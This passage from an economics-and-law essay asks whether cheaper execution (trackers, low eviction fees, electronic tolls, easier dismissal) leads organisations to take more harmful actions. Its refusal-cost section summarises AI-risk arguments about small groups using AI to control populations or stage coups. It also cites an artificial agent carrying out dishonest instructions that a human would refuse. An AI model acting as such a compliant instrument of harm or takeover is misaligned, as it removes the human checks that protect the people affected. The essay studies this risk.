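# Does making actions cheaper to carry out lead organisations to make more harmful decisions?

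## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Execution cost is the money, staff time, delay and worker cooperation involved in carrying out a decision. Databases, tracking devices, automated paperwork and, more recently, AI systems lower that cost. The claim is that these tools also change what organisations decide, and that some of the added decisions are harmful ones that the higher cost had prevented. The opposing view is that the tools only speed up what organisations had already decided to do. Evidence comes from eviction courts, layoffs, immigration enforcement, political surveillance, welfare debt, health insurance, grant cancellations, and experiments with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

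Police surveillance is an example of an action that used to need many people. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Jones* that police had carried out a search in the constitutional sense when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. The FBI then had to get warrants for about 3,000 trackers it had in use, or switch them off. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated how many agents it would take to follow that many people without trackers. A covert tail needs about five agents at a time, so 3,000 targets would need 15,000 agents on duty at once, more than the FBI's total of 13,785 special agents. Following the targets around the clock, with agents working 50-hour weeks, would take about 50,000.

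### The parts of execution cost

An organisation spends money on wages, fees and fuel to carry out an action, and may wait weeks before anything happens. Finding the targets is a separate expense, and often a larger one. An office with a million paper files has to read them all before it can act on any. A database that picks out the relevant thousand removes most of the work, even if each later step costs as much as before.

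Another part of execution cost is refusal cost, which comes from people who may object, delay, leak or decline when told to carry out a decision. Writers on AI have mostly discussed it at the scale of whole states. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) raised the possibility that a small group could control a population without enlisting millions of willing functionaries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops the point for police and armies. It argues that a government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its security forces, because those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and that automation weakens this limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument about dictators, who for now have to rely on other people to run the state. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a coup that a small group could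 mount with highly advanced AI, whereas traditional coups needed numerous conspirators. These papers argue about what could happen, and none of them measures a refusal cost. The same mechanism can operate in an ordinary office, where an artificial agent may carry out dishonest instructions that a human proxy would reject, as *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes.

Execution cost also includes the effort an organisation spends on complaints, appeals and press enquiries when people notice an action, as they do when it takes many people, a public hearing or a visit to someone's door. The model below treats fines and damages separately, but a single tool can lower both these and execution cost. For example, a hidden tracker is cheap to run, and the person it follows is unlikely to sue if they never find out about it.

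A decision counts as harmful here if it is unlawful or mistaken, or if it imposes large losses on people who had no say in it. A court can settle whether a decision was unlawful, and a check of the file can often show that it was mistaken. Harm from large losses is harder to judge, because an organisation can apply a lawful rule correctly and still do great damage to the people affected, and observers may disagree about whether the damage was worth it.

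### A threshold model

Suppose an organisation has a list of cases it could act on, and acting on a given case is worth some amount *v* to it. Carrying out the action costs *c*. The organisation also faces an expected penalty *r*: the chance that someone detects a violation, times the chance that a sanction follows, times the size of the sanction. It acts when

*v* > *c* + *r*.

The rule for *r* comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden 2007) compares *r* with *c*, the ordinary practical cost of doing something. An organisation incurs *c* before every action, but incurs *r* only afterwards, and only if somebody brings a case. The paper gives the example of speeding. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, whereas a car whose computer caps its speed makes the offence impossible, so no police are needed.

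Suppose an organisation has 10,000 possible cases, with values spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, and *r* is zero. When each action costs $600, the organisation acts on the 4,000 cases worth more than that. A new tool cuts the cost to $50, and it acts on 9,500. Suppose also that 5% of the original 4,000 actions are wrongful, and that the rate among the 5,500 added cases is 20% because the organisation has weaker grounds for them. Wrongful actions then rise from 200 to 1,300, or 6.5 times as many, while total actions rise to less than 2.5 times as many.

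Total spending meanwhile falls from $2.4 million to $475,000. Most of the organisation's gain comes from handling the original 4,000 cases more cheaply, which saves $2.2 million, while the 5,500 added cases bring about $1.5 million in net value. A manager could therefore buy the tool just to save money on existing work, and the added cases would follow without anyone having planned them.

The result depends on two assumptions that real cases may not meet. The first is the 20% error rate. A case worth little to the organisation is not necessarily doubtful, since a small debt can be as genuine as a large one. The second is the even spread of values. Cheaper execution changes decisions only on cases worth between the new cost and the old one. If every case were worth more than $600, the organisation would have acted on all of them at the old cost, and the tool would save money without changing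 any decisions. If every case were worth between $100 and $500, the organisation would act on none of them at a cost of $600 or $500, and on all of them at $100.

Many public bodies work to a fixed budget instead of a threshold, but the outcome is similar. An office with $600,000 can pursue 1,000 cases at $600 each, and would sensibly choose the strongest ones. At $50 each, the same budget covers 12,000 cases, which is more than the office has on its list, so it no longer needs to choose.

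Making actions cheaper does not remove barriers unrelated to staff or money. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to increase armed groups' attempts to coordinate with one another in the near term, because distrust, ideology and competition still keep them apart even when AI reduces the technical difficulty.

The model can also be used to estimate how large a penalty would have to be to deter weak cases as the old cost did. After *c* falls to $50, the organisation will not pursue its weaker cases only if *r* reaches $550. One in five of those cases is wrongful, so if one wrongful action in ten leads to a sanction, each sanction has to be $27,500, which is a lot for an action worth a few hundred dollars. But such a penalty would target weak cases better than the old cost did. It adds $550 to the expected cost of a weak case and only about $138 to that of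 a strong one, because one in twenty strong cases is wrongful, so the organisation would still pursue all the strong ones.

### More cases, weaker cases, or a different policy

Three kinds of change can follow when execution gets cheaper. In a volume effect, the organisation applies the same policy to more cases because each case costs less. If the 5,500 added cases in the example had been as sound as the original 4,000, the organisation would have committed 475 wrongful actions, an increase of 275 from volume alone. In a scope effect, the organisation starts acting on weaker or less serious cases that were once not worth pursuing. This accounts for the other 825 additional wrongful actions.

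A policy switch is a change in which option the organisation prefers. Suppose it can also settle each case with a phone call that costs $100 and brings in 60% of the case's value. When formal action costs $600, the call is the better choice in every case. Even for a case worth $1,000, the call yields $500 after costs and formal action yields $400. The organisation phones about 8,300 people and takes no formal action. If the cost of formal action falls to $50 while the organisation's aims and the cost of a call stay the same, formal action becomes the better choice in every case, and the organisation takes 9,500 formal actions.

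The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) describes the same possibility in general terms in *Levels of Friction*. Friction is his word for the practical trouble of doing something, and he advises paying attention to relative as well as absolute friction. Changing it, he writes, "can change the activity in kind, not only degree." His examples mostly concern individuals. After the United States made sports gambling easy and let companies advertise it widely, participation rose sharply, and Mowshowitz considers the change a mistake. Unlike a gambler, an organisation may have budgets, lawyers and a written policy, any of which could keep its conduct steady as actions become easier.

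### Where the idea comes from

Surden's essay is the clearest early statement of the idea. It builds on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's scheme, in which four things regulate behaviour by making it harder or less attractive: law, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world. Surden calls the last group structural constraints. Some are deliberate, such as a fence. Others, which he calls latent structural constraints, are unplanned practical difficulties that protect people even where no law does.

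Surden's main example is old court records, which often contain social security numbers and financial details. Anyone could ask to see them, but a searcher had to visit the records office, request files from a clerk and read through thousands of pages. Few people did this often or at random, and lawmakers had no reason to forbid it. Then courts put searchable documents on public websites, which removed the protection that the effort of searching had provided, without any change in the law. Surden calls such an event a "rights-shift" and compares it to the repeal of a privacy statute, except that no legislature voted on it. He argues that lawmakers tend to miss it because a protection that works without a rule attracts no attention until it fails.

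Surden also argues that the loss tends to be abrupt, because a structural constraint either blocks an activity or leaves it free. The threshold model only partly supports this. The loss is abrupt only if most cases have similar values, so that the falling cost drops below them all at about the same time. If values vary widely, activity grows gradually and is easier to mistake for an ordinary trend. Surden had no data to settle this. He relies on examples, and the longest, about radio tags that a scanner could detect through a briefcase or a wall, assumes a future in which most goods carry them.

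Bankston and Soltani estimated what it costs federal agents to follow one suspect by different methods, assuming an agent costs $50 an hour.

| Method | Staff needed | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars | Five agents throughout | $275 | $275 |
| Covert pursuit on foot | Five agents throughout | $250 | $250 |
| Radio beeper, followed by car | Two agents throughout | $113 | $105 |
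| GPS tracker on the car | Two agents, to fit and remove it | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from AT&T | None in the field | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone location from Sprint | None in the field | $1.25 | $0.04 |

The beeper, a radio transmitter that agents trail from a few miles away, reduced the number of agents needed for surveillance, and the GPS tracker made nearly all of them unnecessary. Using a GPS tracker costs $240, made up of four hours of labour and a $40 monthly fee, whether it runs for a day or for four weeks. Following someone with five cars for four weeks costs $184,800, or 770 times as much. These marginal costs exclude equipment purchases and the time agents spend studying the results, so they overstate the saving for an agency that buys trackers and reads everything they record.

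Bankston and Soltani derived a legal test from these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, its use should count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Jones* inspired the test. He wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." The Supreme Court has since adopted this reasoning in its rulings. In June 2026 it held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from Google. The majority repeated Alito's observation that tailing a suspect used to be difficult and costly, and therefore rare, though Alito himself dissented.

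A price list shows that police could follow more people, but not whether they did. *Chatrie* gives figures for one method, the geofence warrant, with which police draw a boundary around a crime scene and require a company to say which phones were inside it. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Low cost is a plausible reason for the rise, but the method was new, and any successful new method spreads as police forces hear about it. There is also no comparison figure, such as a count of the same investigations in places where police could not use the warrants. Google later made the warrants harder to carry out by moving the data from its own servers to users' phones in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer such requests.

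### Other explanations for the same pattern

The prior-intent explanation is that the organisation had already decided to act and would have done so without the tool. In the model, these are the cases that were already worth more than the old cost. The FBI's response to *Jones* is a small example. Bankston and Soltani cite a news report that in many cases the bureau replaced its trackers with teams of six to eight agents. For those suspects, the tracker had saved money without changing the decision to follow them. This cannot have been true of all 3,000 trackers, because the FBI did not have enough agents to replace them. Prior intent and cheap tools therefore explain different parts of the total, and the useful question is how large each part is.

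Evidence that an organisation wanted to act is therefore only weak evidence that it would have acted without the tool. In the model, an organisation acts only if it sees some value, *v*, in the action, whether or not it has the tool. Showing that the tool made no difference requires evidence that the organisation would have acted anyway. Plans and budgets from before the tool arrived can help, as can a record of what happened when someone took the tool away.

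Organisations already inclined to act may be more likely to buy the tool, a problem known as reverse causation. A police force inclined to follow people will order more trackers, so a comparison of forces with and without trackers will show that the buyers follow more people even if the devices add nothing. The best remedy is to study a tool that somebody else imposed, on a timetable unrelated to what each organisation wanted. If no such case exists, buyers and non-buyers should at least have had similar trends in how often they acted before the purchase.

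Changed incentives can also produce this pattern. A new government may value an action more than the last one did, or a court may weaken the penalty for it, in the same year that the tool arrives. In the model, *v* has risen or *r* has fallen, but a researcher may mistakenly attribute the result to a lower *c*. Separating these effects requires a case where only the incentives or only the tool changed. Political cases seldom offer one, since new leaders often bring new aims and new software together.

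### Cheap help and cheap correction

Making actions easier to carry out can also do good. Surden stresses that latent constraints block harmless and useful conduct along with the unwanted kind. The radio tags that could expose the contents of a briefcase could also find lost stock in a warehouse. He recommends a principle of least constraint, under which society forbids the conduct it knows to be undesirable and permits the rest. Mowshowitz goes further and treats friction as bad by default, to be kept only where something depends on it. The robbery in *Chatrie* illustrates the benefit of easier search. A man took $195,000 from a credit union at gunpoint, and the police ran out of leads until Google's records put Okello Chatrie's phone near the scene. The same request also gave them the movements of 18 other phones.

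Checking also gets cheaper. Suppose a reviewer with good software can examine each of the 5,500 weak cases for $30 and catches 80% of the wrongful ones. The review costs $165,000, less than a tenth of what the organisation saved by adopting the tool, and cuts wrongful actions from 1,300 to 420. But when *r* is zero, the organisation has no financial reason to pay for it, because in the model a wrongful action is worth as much to the organisation as a rightful one. Cheaper checking reduces harm when someone who wants to find the errors is able to look for them.

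The person affected may be the one who challenges a decision. If an appeal costs $500 in time and advice, few people will contest a $300 loss. A tool that drafts the appeal for $20 makes more appeals worthwhile, just as the organisation's tool made more actions worthwhile. Mowshowitz expects this to happen with lawsuits, where AI makes both filing and defending cheaper, though he thinks the help to defenders will be "a highly incomplete solution." The order of events also matters, because an organisation acts first and may do so thousands of times in a day, while each person affected has to learn of the decision, understand that it is wrong and find the tool. If the action removes someone's income or home, a successful appeal can come too late.

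### The questions for each case

Surden suggests that lawmakers ask of any new technology what expense or effort it reduces, what unwanted conduct that expense or effort was limiting, and what else could limit that conduct. The last question is about remedies, and it comes after the factual question of whether the tool increased the conduct. Three other questions help to answer that factual one.

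The claim should specify which part of carrying out an action became cheaper. A tool that finds targets leaves in place the staff who act on them, and they may still object, whereas a tool that replaces those staff saves their wages and also removes their objections.

If an organisation acts more often after an action becomes cheaper, that points to a volume effect. Detecting a change in scope takes more detailed data, such as the size of the claims, the seriousness of the alleged offences, or the share of decisions that a court or reviewer later overturned. To detect a policy switch, researchers need to know what the organisation used to do with the same people.

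Testing the claim requires a comparison. Researchers can compare organisations that have the tool with similar ones that lack it, compare one organisation with itself before the tool arrived or after it was gone, or run an experiment that randomly assigns who can use it. Comparing one organisation over time is easiest, but it is also most easily distorted by changes in incentives. Causes are clearer in an experiment, but the participants usually have less at stake than a police force, a landlord or an insurer.

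## Eviction filings and road tolls: two direct measurements

American landlords must file a court case to evict a tenant, and the court charges a fee. In 2018 the fee was $15 in much of Maryland and $350 in Lee County, Alabama. Because courts record each case, researchers can count how often landlords file at each price. A higher fee raises the price of filing without changing who fills in the forms or whether anyone might refuse to.

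Opening an eviction case, known as filing, is the first step. If the landlord wins, the judge issues a judgment for possession, and an officer such as a sheriff can then remove the tenant. Many cases end without such a judgment. In Washington, D.C., 69% of the non-payment cases from 2018 ended in dismissal and only 12% in a judgment for the landlord, according to Washington Council of Lawyers' *Comments on the Initial Filing Fee for Landlord-Tenant Action* (2021), a letter to the court from eight legal organisations.

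### Fees and filings across the country

Gomory, Massey and colleagues (2023), in *The Racially Disparate Influence of Filing Fees on Eviction Rates*, tested whether landlords file less often where the fee is higher. They collected fees for counties across the United States from online sources and court officials, counting only the minimum a landlord must pay to open a case, which averaged $109. They compared these fees with filing and judgment rates in each census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people, using records from Princeton University's Eviction Lab. They controlled for the rental market, tenant protection laws, political context, race, income and household composition, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *Eviction Filing Fees Impact Filings, Judgements, and Serial Filing Practices*.

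In *When it's cheap to file an eviction case, tenants pay the price*, Gomory, Massey and colleagues (2023) found that filing fees $76 higher (one standard deviation) were associated with filing rates 1.71 percentage points lower and judgment rates 0.49 points lower. An extra $100 was associated with 2.25 fewer filings a year for every 100 renter households. The median neighbourhood has 3.3, so a drop of that size would more than halve its filings.

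By the paper's calculation, raising a fee from $50 to $200 would cut the filing rate by 3.4 points. The effect cannot be that large everywhere, because the whole rate in the median neighbourhood is below 3.4%. The estimate is an average, and neighbourhoods with very many filings probably account for much of it.

Where fees are higher, there are about 29 fewer judgments for every 100 fewer filings. Together, the two results suggest that roughly seven in ten of the missing cases would have ended without a judgment. Gomory adds, in an interview published as Housing Solutions Lab's *The Outsized Impact of Filing Fees on Eviction Rates* (2024), that landlords are often seeking very small sums, so the fee matters a lot when they decide whether a case is worth the trouble. This is the scope effect that the threshold model predicts.

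The estimated effect is much larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. NLIHC puts the difference at 357% for filing rates and 361% for judgment rates. Part of this may come from how the effect is measured. Filing rates start higher in Black neighbourhoods, even at similar levels of poverty, so the same proportional cut removes more percentage points. Gomory and colleagues also argue that landlords in segregated Black areas more often spend little on repairs and screening and file readily, so a change in the price of filing affects more of what they do.

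### When a court case becomes a way to collect rent

Some landlords file for eviction with no intention of removing anyone. Gomory and colleagues define serial filing as a landlord filing more than once within a year against the same household. The landlord files as soon as the rent is late, the tenant pays, and the cycle repeats the next time the tenant falls behind. Large landlords may file automatically on a set day of the month.

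Serial filing reflects a change in how landlords use the courts as well as an increase in cases. When a filing costs $276, the average in Alabama, it makes sense for a landlord to phone a tenant who is a week late or agree on a payment plan. At $15, a filing costs little more than a stern letter and has legal force, so landlords use it to collect debts from tenants they expect to keep. In the fee study, the share of filings that were serial was 3.11 percentage points lower where fees were $76 higher.

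In Washington, D.C., where filing cost $15, only 5.5% of the eviction notices filed in 2018 led to an eviction, DCist reported. The figure was 3.3% in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, according to The Baltimore Banner's *For some Maryland landlords, filing for eviction is a monthly routine*. Maryland law lets tenants pay what they owe and stay, even after a judgment, up to three times a year in most of the state.

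An eviction filing harms tenants even when they keep their home. NLIHC (2020) summarises a study that collected 8.1 million court records from 28 states. Each filing cost the typical renter household about $180 in fines and fees, raising its housing costs for that month by 20%. The case also stays on the tenant's record, where the next landlord can find it. Gomory argues that repeated filing puts tenants in the position of debtors, which makes it hard for them to press for repairs.

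### Does the fee cause the difference?

Alabama had 3.8 eviction filings per 100 renter households in 2018, compared with 14.7 in Mississippi, where the usual filing fee was $65, and 18.8 in Georgia, where the average was $87. Gomory and colleagues open their summary with this contrast. They estimate that each extra $100 in fees lowers the filing rate by 2.25 points, which accounts for less than half of the contrast, so other differences between these states must matter more than the fee. Alabama's fee was $211 higher than Mississippi's, which predicts a gap of 4.7 points, but the actual gap was 10.9. For Georgia, the predicted gap is 4.3 points and the actual gap was 15.

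Such differences are hard to rule out because most of the variation in fees is between states. Thirty-two states charge a single statewide fee, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Renters less likely to be kicked out*. A study of many thousands of neighbourhoods therefore contains far fewer independent fees than neighbourhoods, and anything else that varies by state and affects filing could be mistaken for an effect of the fee.

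Notice rules are one possible explanation. In many places a landlord must warn the tenant and wait some days before filing, whereas Baltimore has required landlords to go to court as soon as rent is overdue, according to NLIHC. A filing in Baltimore therefore partly takes the place of a warning letter, so comparing the city's filing rate with another's can mislead. The Washington lawyers cite an earlier study of six legal barriers to eviction, including fees, in which only notice requirements had a statistically significant link with serial filing. They also point to Houston, which charged $46 when other large Texas cities charged $121 to $146, yet its filing rate was below the group's average. San Jose had one of the lowest rates among California's large cities despite charging less than a quarter of the usual fee.

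Reverse causation is less of a worry. It would require states that dislike evictions to set high fees on purpose, and there is little sign that they do. Many eviction fees are the standard charge for any civil case. In Minnesota, for example, an eviction costs as much to file as a divorce or an adoption. Illinois counties have added surcharges for such things as law libraries. Gomory told the Center for Public Integrity that there is "very little rhyme or reason" for the fees, and told the Housing Solutions Lab that they do not track which party controls a state or how strictly it regulates housing.

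Research using landlords' own accounts gives a much smaller estimate. The economist Daniel Waldinger describes it in *Regulating evictions*, a 2024 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. He and his colleagues obtained monthly ledgers for rental housing in low-income neighbourhoods, mostly in Chicago and Detroit, from 2015 to 2019. Half of the tenants missed rent at some point, and landlords filed for eviction against a quarter, usually once a tenant was at least two or three months behind. The researchers used these patterns to model when landlords evict. Their model predicts that doubling the filing fee in Cook County, which includes Chicago, would reduce evictions by 5%.

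The model predicts a small effect for two reasons. These landlords behaved as if an eviction cost them two to three months' rent, counting lawyers, delay and an empty flat. At the average rent of $900 that is $1,800 to $2,700, so another $76 adds only 3% or 4%. Most of the tenants they evicted were also unlikely to recover, and 85% would have missed at least three of the next twelve payments.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because some landlords wait three months and then file to get the flat back, while others file every month to get the rent. The fee is a small part of the costs for landlords who want the flat back, but most of the costs for those who want the rent. On this reading, cheap filing greatly increases the number of court cases and slightly increases the number of people who lose their homes. But the fee study also found fewer judgments where fees were higher,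 and the ledger model gives no reason to expect a large drop in judgments.

Studying a fee change in one place avoids the problem of comparing states. The Washington lawyers knew of no such study in 2021, but in October 2024 Maryland raised its fee for non-payment cases from $15 to $50, and from $25 to $60 in Baltimore City, according to the state housing department's handout *Renters' Rights & Stabilization Act* (Maryland DHCD, 2024). The Baltimore Banner (2025) found from court data that filings and evictions had each fallen by about 10% by the middle of 2025.

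Later figures show a larger drop. Maryland landlords filed 412,667 cases in 2023, 405,697 in 2024 and a projected 330,140 in 2025, a fall of 19% in the last year. These figures come from slides that Maryland Legal Aid, which represents tenants, presented to legislators, published with Maryland DHCD's *State of Maryland Housing 2026 Update* (2026). Over the same year, filings in the 10 states and 38 cities that the Eviction Lab tracks fell only from 1.25 million to 1.23 million, according to News From The States' *Evictions fell slightly in 2025, but some areas saw upticks, report finds* (2026), so a national trend does not explain Maryland's fall.

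The fall is too large for the fee study's average estimate to explain. A $35 increase should lower the filing rate by about 0.8 points, and Maryland had 43.7 filings per 100 renter households, so the predicted drop is under 2%. Perhaps a fee matters far more where landlords file every month as a routine, which fits the account of serial filing. Perhaps other reforms caused most of the fall. Legal Aid's list of causes includes free lawyers for tenants, notice rules, rental assistance and a requirement that landlords prove they hold a licence. The law on free lawyers dates from 2021 and the licence rule from 2023, and filings barely moved between 2023 and 2024, which gives some support to the fee as the main cause. However, the Banner found that evictions fell as fast as filings. This is evidence against the fee, since a fee that only discouraged landlords from collecting rent through the courts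 would have left evictions about where they were.

Maryland Courts encourages landlords to file non-payment cases electronically, which it describes as fast and convenient. The filing fee rose, but the staff time for each case probably fell, so the net cost of filing may have risen by less than $35.

### Who ends up paying the fee

In many places landlords can add the filing fee to what the tenant owes. This was the Washington lawyers' main objection when the D.C. court proposed to raise its fee. A tenant there can stop an eviction by paying the debt, which usually includes the fee. If landlords recover a $100 fee in seven cases out of ten, each filing costs them $30 on average, while every tenant who pays to stay owes another $100. The fee then deters landlords less and makes it harder for tenants to keep their homes. The lawyers noted that $100 was more than an eighth of the monthly federal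 benefit for poor elderly and disabled people, and asked the court not to raise the fee until the D.C. Council barred landlords from recovering it.

They also doubted that large landlords would care about a higher fee. The hundred biggest in D.C. filed 71% of the cases, and the average tenant in court for unpaid rent owed $1,207, many times the fee. Gomory answers that the fees add up for landlords who file constantly. A landlord who files against 200 tenants every month pays $36,000 a year at $15 a case and $120,000 at $50. He agrees that a law should bar landlords from passing the fee on to tenants, but expects a higher fee to have some effect even without such a law.

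The Banner reported that Maryland's 2024 law stops landlords from passing the eviction filing fee on to tenants, but *Renters' Rights and Stabilization Act of 2024* (2024), by the law firm Silverman Thompson, describes an exception. A landlord may still recover the fee after winning a judgment for possession, if the lease allows it. The rule is fairly well suited to discouraging routine filings, because a landlord who files every month and drops the case when the rent arrives has to pay the fee each time. However, tenants who lose in court, who are often the poorest, can still end up paying it.

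The Maryland Multi-Housing Association, which represents landlords, told the Banner that a higher fee would not reduce filings and that landlords would raise rents to cover it. Tenants may well end up paying some of the cost. But a landlord collects the higher rent whether or not he files, so he still saves $50 for each case he does not bring and has a reason to file less.

Landlords can also evict people without going to court, by shutting off the water or removing the door. The fee study warns that higher fees could push some landlords towards these mostly illegal methods, which court records would not show. The Washington lawyers cite research in which nearly half of forced moves were informal evictions of some kind. A drop in filings is therefore good evidence that landlords are using the courts less, but weaker evidence that fewer tenants are being forced out.

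### Tolls that drivers stop noticing

In the eviction courts, the person who decides whether to file also pays the fee, at least at first. Road tolls allow a different test, of what happens when a tool makes a charge less noticeable to the people who pay it. From the late 1980s, American toll roads, bridges and tunnels began to install electronic collection systems, such as E-ZPass in the north-east, which deduct the toll as a car drives through. In *E-ZTAX* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2009), the economist Amy Finkelstein asked whether tolls rose as a result.

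Finkelstein sought records for all 183 publicly owned toll facilities that were charging in 1985, before any had electronic toll collection, and obtained them for 123, averaging about 50 years of tolls each. By 2005, 87 of the 123 had gone electronic, half of them by 1999. She compared each facility's toll increases before and after the change, using facilities that had not yet switched, or never did, to account for changes that affected tolls everywhere in the same year. Comparing each facility with itself removes the fixed differences between places that are a problem for the eviction study.

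Tolls at an average facility rose by 2% a year. Once a facility had electronic collection, its tolls rose by 1.5 percentage points a year more than they otherwise would have. The share of drivers using electronic collection took about 14 years to settle at around 60%. By then, tolls were between 17% and 38% higher than they would have been with cash alone, depending on the method of estimation, and Finkelstein summarises the range as 20 to 40%. This was mainly because the authorities raised tolls more often. The chance of an increase in any one year nearly doubled from its usual 7.7%, while the size of each increase stayed much the same.

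People who paid cash also paid more, since an authority that raised only the electronic toll would have discouraged drivers from using it.

Finkelstein attributes the rise to salience, the economists' term for how much people notice a charge. In 2007 she surveyed 214 drivers who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show. When she asked what toll they had paid that day, 62% of those who had paid electronically would not guess without prompting, compared with 2% of those who had paid cash. Of the electronic payers, 85% got the amount wrong, compared with 31% of the cash payers. An earlier survey of regular commuters into New York found a similar gap. Electronic payers who were wrong guessed too high on average, so the rise cannot be explained by drivers believing tolls were low. They had lost track of the amount and would be less likely to notice an increase.

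Drivers' behaviour fits this. When tolls were paid in cash, a 10% increase reduced traffic by about 0.6%. As electronic payment spread, this response shrank each year by around a tenth of its original size, and the estimates imply that it would disappear once electronic payment reached its usual 60% share. These traffic estimates come from only 33 toll facilities.

Politicians' behaviour is a better test, because it shows authorities holding back when increases were visible. Under cash collection, toll increases were about 75% smaller in years with a state election. Under electronic collection, this difference largely disappeared. Authorities that wanted more revenue had evidently been waiting for a safe time to raise tolls, and electronic collection reduced their need to wait. The result is clear only for years when the legislature alone was up for election, and the change was close to zero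 in years with a governor's race.

### Was it the cheaper collection?

Electronic collection also saves a great deal of money, mostly on toll collectors' wages, but Finkelstein argues that this does not explain the higher tolls. The saving is the same whether the toll is $1 or $2, so it gives an authority no reason to prefer $2. If the authority were trying to raise a fixed sum after expenses, lower costs would let it reduce the toll.

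She also considered whether tolls might have risen because drivers who saved time by not queuing were willing to pay more. In that case tolls should have risen most on roads with many toll plazas, but if anything they rose less there. Forty bridges and tunnels had at some point switched from collecting in both directions to collecting in one, which halved the number of stops, and tolls hardly changed afterwards.

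Authorities chose when to install the system, so reverse causation is possible here too. An authority that was short of money might have installed it and raised tolls for the same reason. Finkelstein found no unusual change in traffic, revenue or tolls in the five years before adoption, and controlling for construction projects did not change the result. The evidence on timing after adoption is weaker. Tolls rose as more drivers paid electronically, but use of the system grew so steadily that she could not separate its effect from a simple upward trend.

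The toll study shows a way for a tool to change policy that the eviction fee could not. Raising a toll is difficult partly because angry drivers make trouble for the authority and for the politicians who appointed it. Electronic collection reduced that trouble by letting drivers pay without looking at the toll. Savings on staff would appear in a budget, but drivers' reduced attention would not, so an auditor who looked only at running costs would find no reason for tolls to rise.

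It is unclear whether the higher tolls did harm. Finkelstein did not have the data to tell whether the extra money was spent on better roads or on the authorities' own staff. Cash tolls had also been well below the level that would bring in the most revenue.

If inattention is the cause, reminding drivers what they pay should weaken the effect. Some authorities sent users a monthly statement automatically, while others made them ask for one. Finkelstein compared the two groups and found no difference in how much tolls rose, though her estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

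## Layoffs when dismissing or replacing workers gets cheaper

An employer considering cutting a job weighs two costs. The first is the cost of dismissing the worker, which includes severance pay, notice, paperwork and the risk of a lawsuit. The second is the cost of losing the worker's output or paying to get the work done another way. Changes in employment law affect the first cost, and software that can do part of the job affects the second.

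Suppose an employee costs a firm $60,000 a year and produces work worth $58,000. Dismissal would save $2,000 a year, so if it costs $10,000, the firm needs five years to recover the money and will probably keep the employee. If a new law cuts the cost of dismissal to $2,000, the firm recovers it in one year. Suppose instead that dismissal still costs $10,000, but software costing $5,000 a year can do half of the employee's work. The firm would save $60,000 in pay, spend $5,000 on the software and lose output worth $29,000. It would gain $26,000 a year and recover the cost of dismissal in under five months.

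In the threshold model, the new law lowers *c* or *r*, while the software raises *v*. AI that replaces labour therefore makes a layoff worth more to the employer, rather than cheaper to carry out. The employer may also avoid the cost of dismissal by waiting for people to leave and not filling their posts, so cheaper replacement could reduce hiring while dismissals stay flat.

### Italy's 2015 Jobs Act

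Until 2015, an Italian court could order a firm with more than 15 employees to take back a worker it had dismissed unfairly and to pay the wages lost during the trial. Courts ordered this in only about 3,000 cases in a typical year. But trials could be long, and the bill could reach 36 months' pay even for a recent recruit, so employers took the risk seriously.

The Jobs Act, a package of labour reforms, ended reinstatement for most unfair dismissals of permanent employees hired from March 2015. A firm that dismissed one of these workers without a good economic reason owed four months' wages during the first two years of service, rising to 24 months' wages after 12 years. It could instead settle out of court with a tax-free payment, which was about half as much early in a worker's service. People already in permanent jobs kept their old rights.

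The Act mainly reduced the expected penalty for an unfair dismissal, which is *r* in the threshold model. The settlement route also reduced *c*, because it spared the firm a trial. An employer adds the two together, so the reform is a reasonable test of what happens when the total falls. Firms with 15 or fewer employees serve as the comparison, because the new contract changed little for them. The reinstatement rule did not cover them, and they owed at most six months' pay.

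The economists Tito Boeri and Pietro Garibaldi, who had argued for a contract of this kind in 2008, set out a model of the employer's choice. A firm does not dismiss someone as soon as their output falls below their wage, because the job may recover and because dismissal costs money. It waits until output falls below

*R* = *w* − *o* − *iS*,

where *w* is the wage, *o* is the value of waiting in case the job recovers, *i* is the interest rate and *S* is the cost of dismissal. The last term is the interest the firm saves by putting off the payment. If *S* falls from a year's pay to four months' pay and the interest rate is 5%, *R* rises by at least 3.3% of the wage, and the firm dismisses some people it would have kept. It also hires more readily, because it risks less on each recruit. The model therefore predicts more firing and more hiring in the larger firms.

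*Graded Security and Labor Market Mobility* (Boeri and Garibaldi, 2018) tested this with monthly social security records, comparing about 25,000 firms that had always had more than 15 employees before the reform with about 200,000 that had stayed below 13. Firing per worker rose by roughly 50% in the larger firms relative to the smaller ones, and the difference became clear in June 2015, three months after the new contract began. Permanent hiring rose by more than 60% on the same comparison, and conversions of temporary contracts into permanent ones doubled.

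These percentages compare larger firms with smaller ones, and part of each gap comes from declines in the smaller firms. Firing rose in the larger firms and fell in the smaller ones. Permanent hiring stayed fairly steady in the larger firms and fell in the smaller ones, so the larger firms did not hire 60% more people than before. The firing figure also covers only people hired from January 2014 onwards. Firms that hire more have more recent recruits to dismiss, which may explain some of the rise in firing.

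### The hiring subsidy

Two months before the new contract, Italy had introduced a subsidy that exempted employers from social security contributions on each new permanent employee for three years, up to €8,060 a year. The government cut the cap to €3,250 for people hired in 2016.

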